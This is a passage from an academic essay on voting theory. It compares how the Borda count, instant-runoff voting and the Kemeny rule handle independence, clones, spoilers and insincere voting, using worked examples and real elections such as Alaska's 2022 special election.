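Plurality rule violates cancellation. If one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, each candidate has one vote against each rival, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. The Borda count gives each candidate 2 points, but under plurality rule x and z have one first place each and y has none. The Borda count always satisfies cancellation because a candidate's score is the total number of votes it receives across all head-to-head comparisons.

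Young's theorem depends mainly on consistency, however. As Maskin explains, Young showed in 1975 that consistency and equal treatment force the rule to award a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. This requirement excludes instant-runoff voting and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Supporters of those rules can therefore reject the theorem's premise of consistency.

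Ranking consistency is much weaker, because it applies only if the groups agree on the entire ranking. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it. If every group eliminates the same candidate first, that candidate has the fewest first places in each group and therefore in the combined electorate. The same reasoning applies to each later round. Maskin's theorem is therefore more useful in an argument with someone who favours instant-runoff voting. Young's theorem is more useful to someone who doubts that positions reveal intensity but thinks that two districts that agree on a winner should still elect that candidate when they combine.

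### A spoiler with no first places

Maskin says that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers. This is true under Maskin's formal definition of a spoiler, which is narrower than the usual one. The definition starts with a candidate whom every voter ranks last, and who therefore counts as not running. Some voters then move this candidate from last place to first and change nothing else. The candidate is a spoiler if this reverses the order of two others in the collective ranking. Modified IIA forbids the reversal because no voter ranks the candidate between those two, either before or after the move.

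Maskin's stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries shows the kind of case this excludes. Forty percent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. The Borda count elects Kasich whether the 25 percent rank Rubio first or last.

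But a losing candidate can also change the winner without taking any first places. In a seven-voter example usually credited to Peter Fishburn, candidate X always comes directly below A:

| Voters | Ballot with X | Ballot without X |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C, B, A, X | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, A, X, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | A, X, C, B | A, C, B |

Without X, the Borda count gives C 8 points, B 7 and A 6. With X in the race, it gives A 13, B 12, C 11 and X 6. Adding X reverses the order of the other three and moves A from last place to first, even though X finishes last and every voter considers X worse than A.

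X is a clone of A, since every voter ranks the two next to each other. Adding X widens A's lead by one point on every ballot that ranks A above a rival, and it never widens a rival's lead over A. Four voters prefer A to C, so A gains four points on C and goes from two points behind to two points ahead. Two voters prefer A to B, so A gains two points on B and goes from one point behind to one point ahead.

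Maskin's definition does not cover this case because X never reaches the top of a ballot. Suppose X starts at the bottom of all seven ballots, which has the same effect as not running. Three voters leave X there, and four move X up to the place just below A. These four now rank X between A and C, and two of them also rank X between A and B, so modified IIA allows the order of both pairs to change in the result. Yet C wins if X stays out and loses if X runs, which makes X a spoiler in the ordinary sense. Modified IIA prevents a newcomer from hurting a similar candidate by taking first places, but not from helping one by taking the places below it.

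Maskin's example of preference intensity has the same structure. In the election that x wins, 45 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z, so z comes directly below x on every ballot. If z withdraws, y beats x by 55 to 45. The ballots would be the same whether z was an independent candidate whose position showed how much the 45 voters disliked y or an ally whom x's party had entered to win the election. A rule that uses only the ballots must therefore elect x in both cases or in neither.

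### How far clones can push the result

Each clone that every voter ranks directly below A increases A's lead over a rival by the number of voters who prefer A to that rival. A party that adds enough clones can therefore make A win, however far behind A starts, as long as for each rival there is at least one voter who prefers A.

In the twelve-voter example, A starts 5 points behind C and 1 point behind B, and five voters prefer A to each of them. One clone brings A level with C. With two clones, X and Y, the ballots are as follows:

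| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, X, Y, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, A, X, Y |
| 3 | C, B, A, X, Y |

A now wins with 34 points, against 29 for C, 25 for B, 22 for X and 10 for Y. Seven of the twelve voters still prefer both B and C to A. The Borda count never elects a candidate who loses head to head against everyone else, but this no longer rules out A, because A beats X and Y by 12 to 0.

Such a result can occur without anyone planning it. Suppose eleven voters are at the points 0 to 10 on a line and prefer candidates closer to them. Candidate A is at 5¼ and B is at 6¼, so A wins by 6 votes to 5. Two more candidates enter on the right, at 8¼ and 10¼. A still beats every other candidate head to head, but B now wins the Borda count with 22 points to A's 21, while the newcomers get 17 and 6. This happens because voters on the right place the newcomers between B and A more often than voters on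 the left do. B benefits from having candidates on its side who are further from the centre, even if they stand only to win.

### Kiribati and the replies

Kiribati used a form of the Borda count from 1979 to 2002 to choose the candidates for its presidential elections. Members of parliament ranked four nominees, however many there were, and the leading candidates went on to a popular vote. In a 2002 study of elections in the Pacific, the political scientist Benjamin Reilly reported that factions in parliament used strategic nominations and rankings to keep popular contenders off the final ballot.

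This shows that politicians recognise and use the opportunity. It is weaker evidence about public elections, because a few dozen members of parliament can coordinate much more easily than thousands of voters. The limit of four rankings also changed the incentives, and some of the manipulation came from burying (insincerely ranking a strong rival low) rather than from nominations.

The most practical reply from defenders of the Borda count is to limit nominations, for example by allowing each party only one candidate. This would stop a party from openly entering clones, but not from encouraging friendly independents to run. It also wouldn't keep out the two newcomers on the right if they belonged to different parties.

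Cloning can also backfire. In the twelve-voter example, even A's opponents ranked A above X and Y. Suppose instead that A's party enters only X, and the seven voters who dislike A rank X directly above A. X then lies between A and both rivals on those seven ballots, so A loses seven points relative to each rival, more than the five gained from A's supporters. A party therefore needs a clone whom its opponents also rank below its main candidate. An obscure or less competent colleague would do, so finding one may not be hard.

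Rivals can respond with clones of their own. If A's party enters k clones and C's party enters j, and voters rank each clone directly below its party's main candidate, C's lead over A becomes 5 + 7j − 5k. With equal numbers of clones, C stays ahead because more voters prefer C to A than A to C. But C's party has to enter enough clones to preserve the lead, and voters have to rank a much longer ballot.

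A more theoretical reply is that the ballots with X contain more information than the ballots without X, which fits Saari's view that Arrow's condition discards useful information. This defence could work in the seven-voter example, where majorities prefer C to B, B to A and A to C once X withdraws, so none of the three is the obvious winner. It fails in the twelve-voter example, where C beats both A and B head to head. The only new information there is that every voter ranks X and Y below A, which is no reason to prefer A to C.

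The philosopher Michael Dummett, who was sympathetic to the Borda count, discussed the same device in 1998. He did not think people would often use it deliberately, but he accepted that it revealed a defect in the count and looked for a way to adjust the scores. By Gendler's theorem, any adjusted rule that removes this defect must violate modified IIA if it still ranks four or more candidates, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and respects unanimous preferences. Clone independence, which instant-runoff voting satisfies, is therefore incompatible with the part of Arrow's condition that the Borda count keeps.

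## Which part of independence does instant-runoff voting keep?

Instant-runoff voting keeps two forms of independence. Removing the candidate who finishes last leaves the others in the same order (*bottom independence*), and replacing a candidate with several clones neither helps nor hurts that group or anyone else (*clone independence*). Neither guarantee covers removing a strong candidate who loses in the final round, and the presence of such a candidate can make the Condorcet winner lose.

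Instant-runoff voting violates modified IIA, the part of Arrow's condition that the Borda count satisfies. In the twelve-voter example, if the five voters who rank A, C, B move A to the bottom, C overtakes B and wins by 8 to 4. This happens even though C stays directly above B on those ballots. Every voter now ranks A last, so the result is the same as if A had withdrawn.

### Removing the candidate in last place

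Bottom independence follows from how instant-runoff voting counts ballots. The first round eliminates the candidate who will finish last, and every later round depends only on how voters rank the remaining candidates. If the eliminated candidate had never run, the count would have started at the second round. In the twelve-voter example, C is eliminated first and B then beats A by 7 to 5, which is also the result if C does not run.

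The guarantee applies repeatedly. If ten candidates stand, we can remove the bottom seven one at a time, starting with the last, and the top three stay in the same order. But removing a weak candidate out of order can still change the result. If the candidate in ninth place withdraws and the one in tenth place stays, the ninth candidate's votes may keep the tenth from being eliminated first and change the later rounds.

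Plurality rule fails this test in the twelve-voter example. It ranks C last, and if C withdraws, B overtakes A by 7 to 5. The Borda count fails it too, since removing the last-placed X from the seven-voter example reversed the order of the other three.

The guarantee can fail under some tie-breaking rules. If officials settle a tie by looking at earlier counts, removing the last-placed candidate also removes the first count, which may have settled the tie. Parallel-universes tie-breaking, which keeps every possible result, avoids this problem.

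### Splitting a candidate into clones

Suppose two candidates, A1 and A2, replace A in the twelve-voter example. Every voter ranks A1 and A2 next to each other. Three of A's five supporters put A1 first, and the other two put A2 first.

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A2 | 2 | out | |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | out |

A2 drops out, both of A2's ballots pass to A1, and the count from the second round on is the same as before, so B still wins. Under plurality rule, the split would have made A's side lose the election, because B would have had four first places to A1's three.

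Freeman and colleagues explain why this always works. In the first round, the clones split the first places that the original candidate would have had, and everyone else's total is unchanged. So the first candidate eliminated is either a clone or the one who would have been eliminated anyway. When a clone is eliminated while others remain, its ballots all pass to another clone, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The last remaining clone therefore has the same votes the original candidate would have had, and the count continues as if there had been only one.

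*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) opens with Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. Instant-runoff voting would have eliminated Dunne. If all of Dunne's supporters had ranked one of the other two next, Zimmerman would have needed about 62 percent of them to win.

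The guarantee assumes that voters can rank every candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) note in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* that some places limit the number of rankings, and Minneapolis allows only three. Suppose three clones replace C in the twelve-voter example, and C's three supporters use all three rankings on them. Once the clones are eliminated, these ballots cannot transfer to B, so A beats B by 5 to 4.

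The proof also assumes exact clones, but in an electorate of thousands, a few voters will nearly always rank someone else between two similar candidates. The proof then no longer applies, though if only a few voters do this, the result will usually be the same, because almost all the votes still transfer among the similar candidates.

### What singles the rule out

Instant-runoff voting belongs to a family of *runoff scoring rules*, which award points for places on the ballot, eliminate the candidate with the lowest score and then rescore the remaining candidates. Instant-runoff voting gives a point only for first place. Baldwin's rule uses Borda points, and Coombs' rule eliminates whoever has the most last-place votes. All of them satisfy bottom independence, for the reason already given.

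Freeman and colleagues proved that instant-runoff voting is the only clone-independent member of this family, leaving aside rules that never return a single ranking. Coombs' rule, for example, is not clone-independent. In the twelve-voter example, A has seven last places and B has five, so A drops out and C beats B. Suppose two clones replace A, and A's seven opponents divide their last places four and three. B then has the most last places, with five, and drops out. The five voters who had B last now have C last, so C drops out too. A clone of A wins, even though seven of the twelve voters rank both clones below B and C.

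The same paper characterises the whole family, using bottom independence and a condition called consistency at the bottom. If two separate groups of voters have any last-placed candidates in common, the combined electorate must put exactly those candidates last. Lederer (2026), in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, finds it hard to see why anyone should want this condition, and proves a theorem that does without it. The theorem covers rules that may return several tied rankings, and instant-runoff voting is the only one that satisfies all of the following:

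- Standardness: the rule treats voters alike and candidates alike, and enough copies of one electorate outweigh any other electorate added to them.
- Quasi-reinforcement: suppose two separate electorates rank the same candidates, and the rule returns every one of the first electorate's winning rankings for the second as well. For the two together, it must return exactly the first electorate's winning rankings.
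- Bottom independence: if we delete the last candidate in a winning ranking, what is left of that ranking still wins.
- Minority protection: with m candidates, nobody whom more than 1/m of the voters rank first can finish last.

Instant-runoff voting satisfies minority protection because, with m candidates, the average share of first places is 1/m. A candidate with more than that share has more first places than the lowest candidate and so cannot be eliminated first. In the twelve-voter example, the average is four first places, and A has five and is therefore safe from being eliminated first. The Borda count violates minority protection because it ranks A last.

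Quasi-reinforcement is weaker than it may sound, because it concerns whole rankings. A candidate can win in two districts and lose when they vote together:

| Voters | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, B, A | A, B, C |

In District 1, C drops out and B beats A by 7 to 6. In District 2, A drops out and B beats C by 7 to 6. In the combined electorate, A and C have nine first places each and B has eight, so B finishes last. The two districts agreed on the winner but not on the rest of the ranking, so quasi-reinforcement does not apply. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) cites a result by Dan Felsenthal and Hannu Nurmi that such reversals can occur even where the rule elects a Condorcet winner.

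Lederer's theorem shows that a supporter of the rule has to accept minority protection. In the twelve-voter example, this forbids the majority ranking C, B, A, because A may not finish last. That is reasonable for a shortlist that should reflect different groups of voters, but harder to defend when there is one office to fill. Avoiding last place is then worth nothing in itself to A's supporters, yet it means that B or C has to be eliminated first, although majorities prefer both to A.

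Instant-runoff voting also satisfies a stronger condition of the same kind, which has more effect on who wins. If more than half the voters rank every member of a group of candidates above all the others, a member of that group must win. Seven of the twelve voters rank B and C above A, so A cannot win, however the seven divide their first places between B and C. Plurality rule elects A, which violates the condition.

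### The Kemeny rule

The Young–Kemeny rule keeps more of this kind of independence. It picks the ranking that agrees most with the ballots, counting one agreement each time a voter orders a pair of candidates as the ranking does. In the twelve-voter example, the ranking C, B, A has 22 agreements out of a possible 36, while the instant-runoff ranking B, A, C has 16.

The Kemeny rule satisfies bottom independence and *top independence*, which requires the other candidates to stay in order when the winner is deleted. If another order of the remaining candidates agreed better with the ballots, placing the winner above them in that order would give a better full ranking than the one the rule chose. Lederer showed in 2024 that the Kemeny rule is the only one that combines standardness, top and bottom independence, a full version of reinforcement, and the requirement that the result match the ballot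 when there is only one voter.

Instant-runoff voting fails top independence. In the example it ranks the candidates B, A, C, but if B withdraws, C beats A by 7 to 5. This matters whenever people use the order of elimination to choose a replacement for a winner who withdraws. Arrow wanted a full ranking so that it could be used in this way.

Maine's Democrats came close to doing so in 2026. Hannah Pingree won their June primary for governor, ahead of Nirav Shah, Troy Jackson and Shenna Bellows, in that order. In July Graham Platner's Senate campaign collapsed, and the three losing candidates became leading contenders to replace him. News outlets routinely called Shah the runner-up. But Rosenman (2026), in *A ranked-choice election in Maine*, found from the individual ballots that Bellows would have beaten both Shah and Jackson head to head, although she was eliminated before either of them.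 She led Shah by 45 to 43 percent and Jackson by 48 to 33, with the remaining ballots listing neither candidate in the pair. Second place in the count is therefore weak evidence of being the voters' second choice. It is still unclear from these figures who would have won an instant-runoff recount without Pingree, since Bellows might again have been eliminated early.

The Kemeny rule also has drawbacks. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, though this hardly matters with five candidates, because they have only 120 possible rankings. The rule does not protect minorities, and it puts A last in the twelve-voter example. Lederer also cites a case in which one voter almost reverses the whole result by swapping two candidates near the bottom of a ballot.

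The rule's most serious drawback in an election is that it is not clone-independent. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C, five rank B, C, A, and four rank C, A, B. The best ranking is B, C, A, with 23 agreements, so B wins. Now add a second B, whom all thirteen voters rank directly below the first. The ranking with A on top, then both Bs, then C, has 51 agreements, against 50 for both Bs, then C, then A, so B's party loses the election to A because it entered a clone.

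With four or more candidates, the three rules compare as follows:

| Condition | Borda count | Instant-runoff voting | Kemeny rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified IIA | yes | no | no |
| Bottom independence | no | yes | yes |
| Top independence | no | no | yes |
| Clone independence | no | yes | no |

### Which of the clones wins?

Clone independence determines whether some member of a group wins, but not which one. In the twelve-voter example, B and C are clones because every voter ranks them next to each other. If only one of them stands, that candidate beats A by 7 to 5. If both stand, instant-runoff voting still elects one of them, as clone independence requires, but it elects B even though eight of the twelve voters prefer C.

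A stricter condition, *composition consistency*, rules out this result. It requires the rule to give the same answer as a two-stage election, which first treats each group of clones as a single candidate and then chooses within the winning group. Here the pair would beat A in the first stage, and C would beat B in the second. Gilbert Laffond and co-authors introduced the condition in 1996, apparently unaware of Nicolaus Tideman's earlier work on clones.

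Berker and colleagues prove that composition consistency implies clone independence, and show that instant-runoff voting satisfies only clone independence. Their own example also has twelve voters, nine of whom prefer the losing clone to the winning one. Split Cycle and several other clone-independent rules also fail composition consistency. One version of Ranked Pairs, which uses a chosen voter's ballot to break ties, satisfies it but does not treat voters alike.

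The difference affects how candidates behave. Bhaskar Dutta and co-authors proved in 2001 that under any rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, some candidate will sometimes do better by withdrawing. Berker and colleagues show that clone independence removes this incentive if every candidate would rather see a fellow clone win than an outsider. Running is then always safe, but candidates may not believe it, because seeing why requires following the transfers through every round. Berker and colleagues suggest that this is one reason American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections. In a two-stage count, the safety would be obvious, because the groups of clones would compete with each other before their members were counted separately.

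Berker and colleagues also give an algorithm that turns any voting rule that treats candidates alike into one that satisfies composition consistency. Modified this way, instant-runoff voting would elect C in the twelve-voter example. The change would rarely affect the result of a public election, however, because two candidates are not clones if even one voter ranks a third candidate between them.

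### A spoiler in second place

In the twelve-voter example, instant-runoff voting eliminates C, the Condorcet winner, first because only three voters rank it first. Five voters rank A first and four rank B first, and all nine rank C second. C therefore beats A by seven votes to five and B by eight to four, but has the fewest first places.

A is a spoiler here, since C wins if A withdraws, and neither of the rule's guarantees prevents this. A finishes second, so bottom independence does not apply to A's withdrawal. A is not a clone of anyone, so clone independence guarantees only that B or C will win. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit have proposed a condition called immunity to spoilers that would cover this case. If x would win without y, and a majority prefers x to y, then x must still win when y enters and does not win. Their rule, Split Cycle, satisfies this condition, but instant-runoff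 voting does not.

Alaska's first statewide election under the rule, a special election for Congress in August 2022, followed the same pattern. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, gives the official count:

| Candidate | First round | Second round |
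|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 86,026 |
| Begich | 53,810 | out |

Of Begich's ballots, 27,053 passed to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, while 11,290 ranked nobody else and dropped out of the count. Peltola won. The state later released the individual ballots, from which Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out how Begich would have done head to head:

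| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first. Palin was the spoiler, since Begich would have beaten Peltola without her, and she would have lost head-to-head to either rival. The Borda count, with no points for unranked candidates, would have elected Begich on the same ballots, with 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717 and Palin's 149,644, though people might have voted differently under that rule.

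The head-to-head figures leave out voters who ranked neither candidate in a pair. For Begich against Peltola, these are the 21,272 people who voted only for Palin. The result would be reversed only if about 70 percent of them preferred Peltola. That is unlikely, because Palin's supporters who ranked a second choice preferred Begich by 34,049 to 3,652.

If the two Republicans had been clones, Palin's candidacy could not have caused Peltola to win. But of the 112,783 voters who ranked one of them first, only 61,102 ranked the other second. The rest chose Peltola second or nobody. Clone independence protects candidates whom voters regard as interchangeable, and candidates from the same party may not be.

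### How often does this happen?

Such results have been rare so far. David McCune and Jennifer Wilson found spoilers in two of 170 American ranked-choice elections. The 2023 survey by Graham-Squire and McCune covers 182 elections in which nobody had a majority of first places. Spoilers affected three, or 1.6 percent, and in two the rule failed to elect a Condorcet winner. At least a hundred other American elections had a candidate with a majority, which rules out both problems, so including them would lower both rates.

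More recent data point the same way. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined 538 American elections, 28 of them for offices in the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff voting failed to elect that candidate only twice, once in Alaska and once in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009.

The two elections without a Condorcet winner also had spoilers, but they are poor evidence against instant-runoff voting in particular. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes head to head, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the instant-runoff count, but would have lost to Manigo if Resnick had not stood. Any rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority would have a spoiler in this race, because whoever won would lose to one of the other two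 if the third withdrew.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) studied about 4,000 ranked elections, some 2,000 of them political, in its *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*. It found that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods (those that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one) were the least prone to spoilers. The two almost always chose the same winner.

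Spoilers are more common when several candidates win seats. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied 999 Scottish council elections held under the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of instant-runoff voting. In 49 of them, removing a losing candidate would have changed who won seats. Much of the increase comes from the Scottish system's use of a vote quota and surplus transfers to fill seats. When the researchers instead repeatedly eliminated the weakest candidate until only enough remained to fill the seats, the number fell to six. The remaining candidates are those at the top of the instant-runoff ranking, so the ranking was very stable on these ballots.

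In the same study, giving the seats to the candidates with the most first-place votes produced spoilers in 105 elections. The Borda count produced them in 165 elections when candidates missing from a ballot received some points, and in 44 when they received none. All the ballots came from elections under the Scottish system, and parties would probably nominate differently under another rule. In particular, nobody had a reason to enter the clones that the Borda count rewards.

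Low rates in past elections do not show that instant-runoff voting works well with three strong candidates, since most elections do not have three. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) simulated more demanding contests. They used a large survey to place voters in each American state on a line from left to right, then drew four candidates at random from those voters. Every voter ranked the four from nearest to farthest. In most states the instant-runoff winner was, on average, much further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner was, and the gap was widest in states where voters clustered at the two ends of the line.

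McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, reran the exercise with more realistic voters, many of whom ranked only some of the candidates. Most of the difference between instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet methods disappeared. This only partly favors instant-runoff voting, because the Condorcet methods also elected less moderate candidates than before. A centrist who needs second-place rankings to win doesn't get them from voters who rank only one candidate.

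### The defenders' replies

Defenders usually compare instant-runoff voting with plurality rule, which it replaces in most places that adopt it. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting in the United States, argues in *Defining the spoiler effect* that voters who split between similar candidates in the first round can come together in later ones, so new candidates can run without ruining anyone's chances. The comparison is strong. Plurality rule would also have elected Peltola in Alaska, so Begich's supporters lost nothing by the change. In the twelve-voter example, plurality rule elects A, whom seven voters rank last.

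Instant-runoff voting never elects a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head, because the winner has to beat someone in the final round, as *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out. In Alaska, Palin's candidacy could determine which of her rivals won, but she could not win herself.

FairVote also objects to the word "spoiler" in some of these cases and calls the examples misleading. The objection has some force, since the word suggests a minor candidate who draws off a few votes, and Palin had more first places than Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune agree that it doesn't seem strange for a strong candidate's withdrawal to change a race. But they also describe the result from the electorate's point of view. Alaskans preferred Begich to Peltola, but switched to Peltola when they were also offered Palin, whom they liked less than either. Avoiding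 the word "spoiler" does not make this easier to justify. Graham-Squire and McCune still conclude that the election need not invalidate the rule, because the race was close and unusual and every ranking method has weaknesses.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, responding on his blog to Rosenman's analysis of Maine, asked why anyone should care about head-to-head results, since the intensity of people's preferences could matter too. That is a reason to doubt Condorcet methods, but it does little to support instant-runoff voting, which measures intensity no better. The Borda count is at least an attempt to measure intensity, and it also elects C in the twelve-voter example.

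*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) calls the pattern of votes in Alaska exceptionally rare but defends the result on grounds of freedom of association. People with similar views may want to choose their own candidate without input from their opponents. Among Alaskans who ranked a Republican first, Palin led Begich by 58,973 to 53,810. Begich beat her head to head only because Peltola's supporters preferred him by 47,407 to 4,645. The freedom of association argument explains why Palin, rather than Begich, should face Peltola in the final round, but not why Peltola should win the seat over Begich, whose lead over her came from 34,049 Palin supporters who ranked him second. The count never reached those second choices because Palin was still in the race when it ended.

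## How open is each rule to insincere voting?

Under both rules, voters can sometimes get a better result by ranking candidates insincerely. Under the Borda count, they can do so by ranking a strong rival near the bottom. This doesn't help under instant-runoff voting, but ranking a second choice first sometimes does. Most studies find that instant-runoff voting gives groups of voters fewer chances to gain than the Borda count does. It is most vulnerable in elections like the twelve-voter example, where it eliminates a widely acceptable candidate first.

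### Why some insincerity always pays

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking. With two candidates, majority rule is strategy-proof, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no comparable rule exists for three or more candidates. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts all profiles, always names a single winner and gives at least three candidates some chance of winning.

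The theorem resembles Arrow's because strategy-proofness implies a form of independence called *strong monotonicity*. Suppose x wins, and some voters then change their ballots but still rank x above everyone they ranked below x before. Strong monotonicity requires x to win again, however those voters have rearranged the other candidates. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite showed in 1977 that a voting rule with unrestricted domain is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies this condition.

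To see why a strategy-proof rule must satisfy this condition, suppose one voter makes a change of this kind and the winner changes from x to y. If the old ballot ranked y above x, a voter who sincerely held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranked x above y, so does the new one, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. In both cases, the rule is not strategy-proof. If several voters change their ballots, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

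Strong monotonicity in turn implies a version of IIA for winners. Suppose x wins in one profile and y wins in another, although every voter orders x and y the same way in both. In each profile, move x and y into every voter's top two places, keeping their existing order, and arrange each voter's other candidates below them in the same order in both profiles. By strong monotonicity, x still wins in the first profile and y in the second. The two profiles are now identical, so the same ballots would have two different winners, which is impossible. It then follows, by an argument like Arrow's, that one voter is a dictator. Iain McLean's defence of IIA as a limit on tactical voting rests on this connection.

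The ballot change that showed instant-runoff voting violating IIA in the twelve-voter example is also a successful manipulation. By switching from A, C, B to C, A, B, the two voters changed the winner from B to C, whom they prefer to B.

As with Arrow's theorem, the conclusion depends on unrestricted domain, which allows voters to rank the candidates in any order. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) considers voters whose rankings are restricted. It requires a rule to satisfy the Pareto principle and IIA, treat voters equally and candidates equally, produce a decisive result, and be strategy-proof even against groups. On any set of rankings where some rule meets all these conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. For example, if the candidates stand along a line and voters prefer those closer to them, the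 rule that meets the conditions elects the Condorcet winner. Neither the Borda count nor instant-runoff voting always elects that candidate.

Voters whose opinions fit a line could still submit rankings that do not fit it. Dasgupta and Maskin show that a suitable extension of majority rule remains safe against such insincere voting, as long as the voters' true rankings can never produce a Condorcet cycle. Election officials cannot guarantee this condition in advance, so for public elections it matters how often insincere voting benefits the voter and what form it takes.

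### Burying a rival under the Borda count

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) distinguishes two basic strategies. *Compromising* means raising an acceptable candidate above your favourite to stop someone worse. *Burying* means lowering your favourite's closest rival below candidates you like less. The Borda count is open to both, but burying is the more distinctive problem, because voters have no reason to do it under plurality rule or instant-runoff voting.

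Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins the Borda count by 8 points to 7. If the two voters who prefer B submit B, C, A instead, A loses a point on each of their ballots and B wins by 7 to 6, even though three of the five voters rank A first.

The strategy becomes more powerful as the number of candidates grows. A voter who honestly ranks B first and A second gives B a one-point lead over A. With m candidates, moving A to the bottom increases that lead to m − 1 points. Suppose there are ten candidates and 100 voters. 89 voters rank A first and B second, and the other 11 rank B first and A second. Honest ballots give A 889 points and B 811. If the 11 move A to last place, A falls to 801 and B wins. This example is as favourable to B as possible, since everyone else ranks B second, but it shows that a small group can change the winner without nominating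 any clones.

Burying a rival can backfire, because each point it takes from the rival goes to another candidate. In the twelve-voter example, C wins the Borda count. If B's four supporters rank C below A, C falls from 15 points to 11, but A rises from 10 to 14 and wins, which is their worst result. If A's five supporters rank C last, B wins with 16 points, which is their worst result. No group of voters in this example can get a winner they prefer by changing their ballots, so the Borda count is less open to insincere voting here than instant-runoff voting.

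When two groups bury each other's candidate, they may elect someone nearly everyone dislikes. Suppose ten voters rank A, B, C, ten rank B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B:

| Who buries the rival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| B's ten supporters | 21 | 30 | 12 |
| A's ten supporters | 31 | 20 | 12 |
| Both groups | 21 | 20 | 22 |

If only one group buries the rival, that group's favourite wins. If both do, C wins with 22 points, although 20 of the 21 voters like C least. Each group therefore has an incentive to convince the other that it will bury the rival whatever the other does. If B's supporters believe that all ten of A's supporters will rank B last, B cannot win, and their best response is to vote honestly, which elects A.

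The bad result in this example occurs only if every member of both groups buries the other group's candidate. If one of B's supporters votes honestly, A wins with 22 points to C's 21. If one of A's supporters votes honestly instead, all three candidates tie at 21. A few more sincere votes for C would make the result much less fragile. Under instant-runoff voting, burying would not change the winner with these 21 ballots. C is eliminated with one first-place vote, and A then beats B by 11 to 10, wherever the two large groups rank each other's candidate.

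### Compromising under instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting, voters cannot help a candidate x win by burying a rival, that is, by moving someone they already rank below x further down the ballot. As long as x remains in the race, each ballot counts either for x or for someone ranked above x. Rearranging the candidates below x therefore cannot change any round before x's elimination, or whether x wins.

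Douglas Woodall called part of this property *later-no-harm*, meaning that adding a lower-ranked candidate to your ballot cannot hurt anyone you rank higher. The Borda count violates it. In the five-voter example, B loses because B's two supporters give A second place. If the rule gives no points to unranked candidates, they can make B win by 7 to 6 by listing only B, without submitting a false ranking.

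Later-no-harm lets voters rank a second choice without hurting their first, but it also limits how much the second choice can affect the result. Woodall reported that Dummett had called the property "quite unreasonable". In the twelve-voter example, C's nine second places never count. A rule that used second choices earlier could elect C, but then B's supporters might regret ranking C.

Because C is eliminated early, A's supporters can also compromise. All five like B least, and two of them can elect C instead of B by putting C first. They lose nothing by doing so, since A would have lost the final round to B anyway. If only one switches, all three candidates have four first places, and C wins unless the tie-break eliminates C.

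Under instant-runoff voting, a group of voters can gain by voting insincerely whenever there is a Condorcet winner who isn't elected. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the elected candidate, and if everyone in that majority ranked the Condorcet winner first, that candidate would win in the first round.

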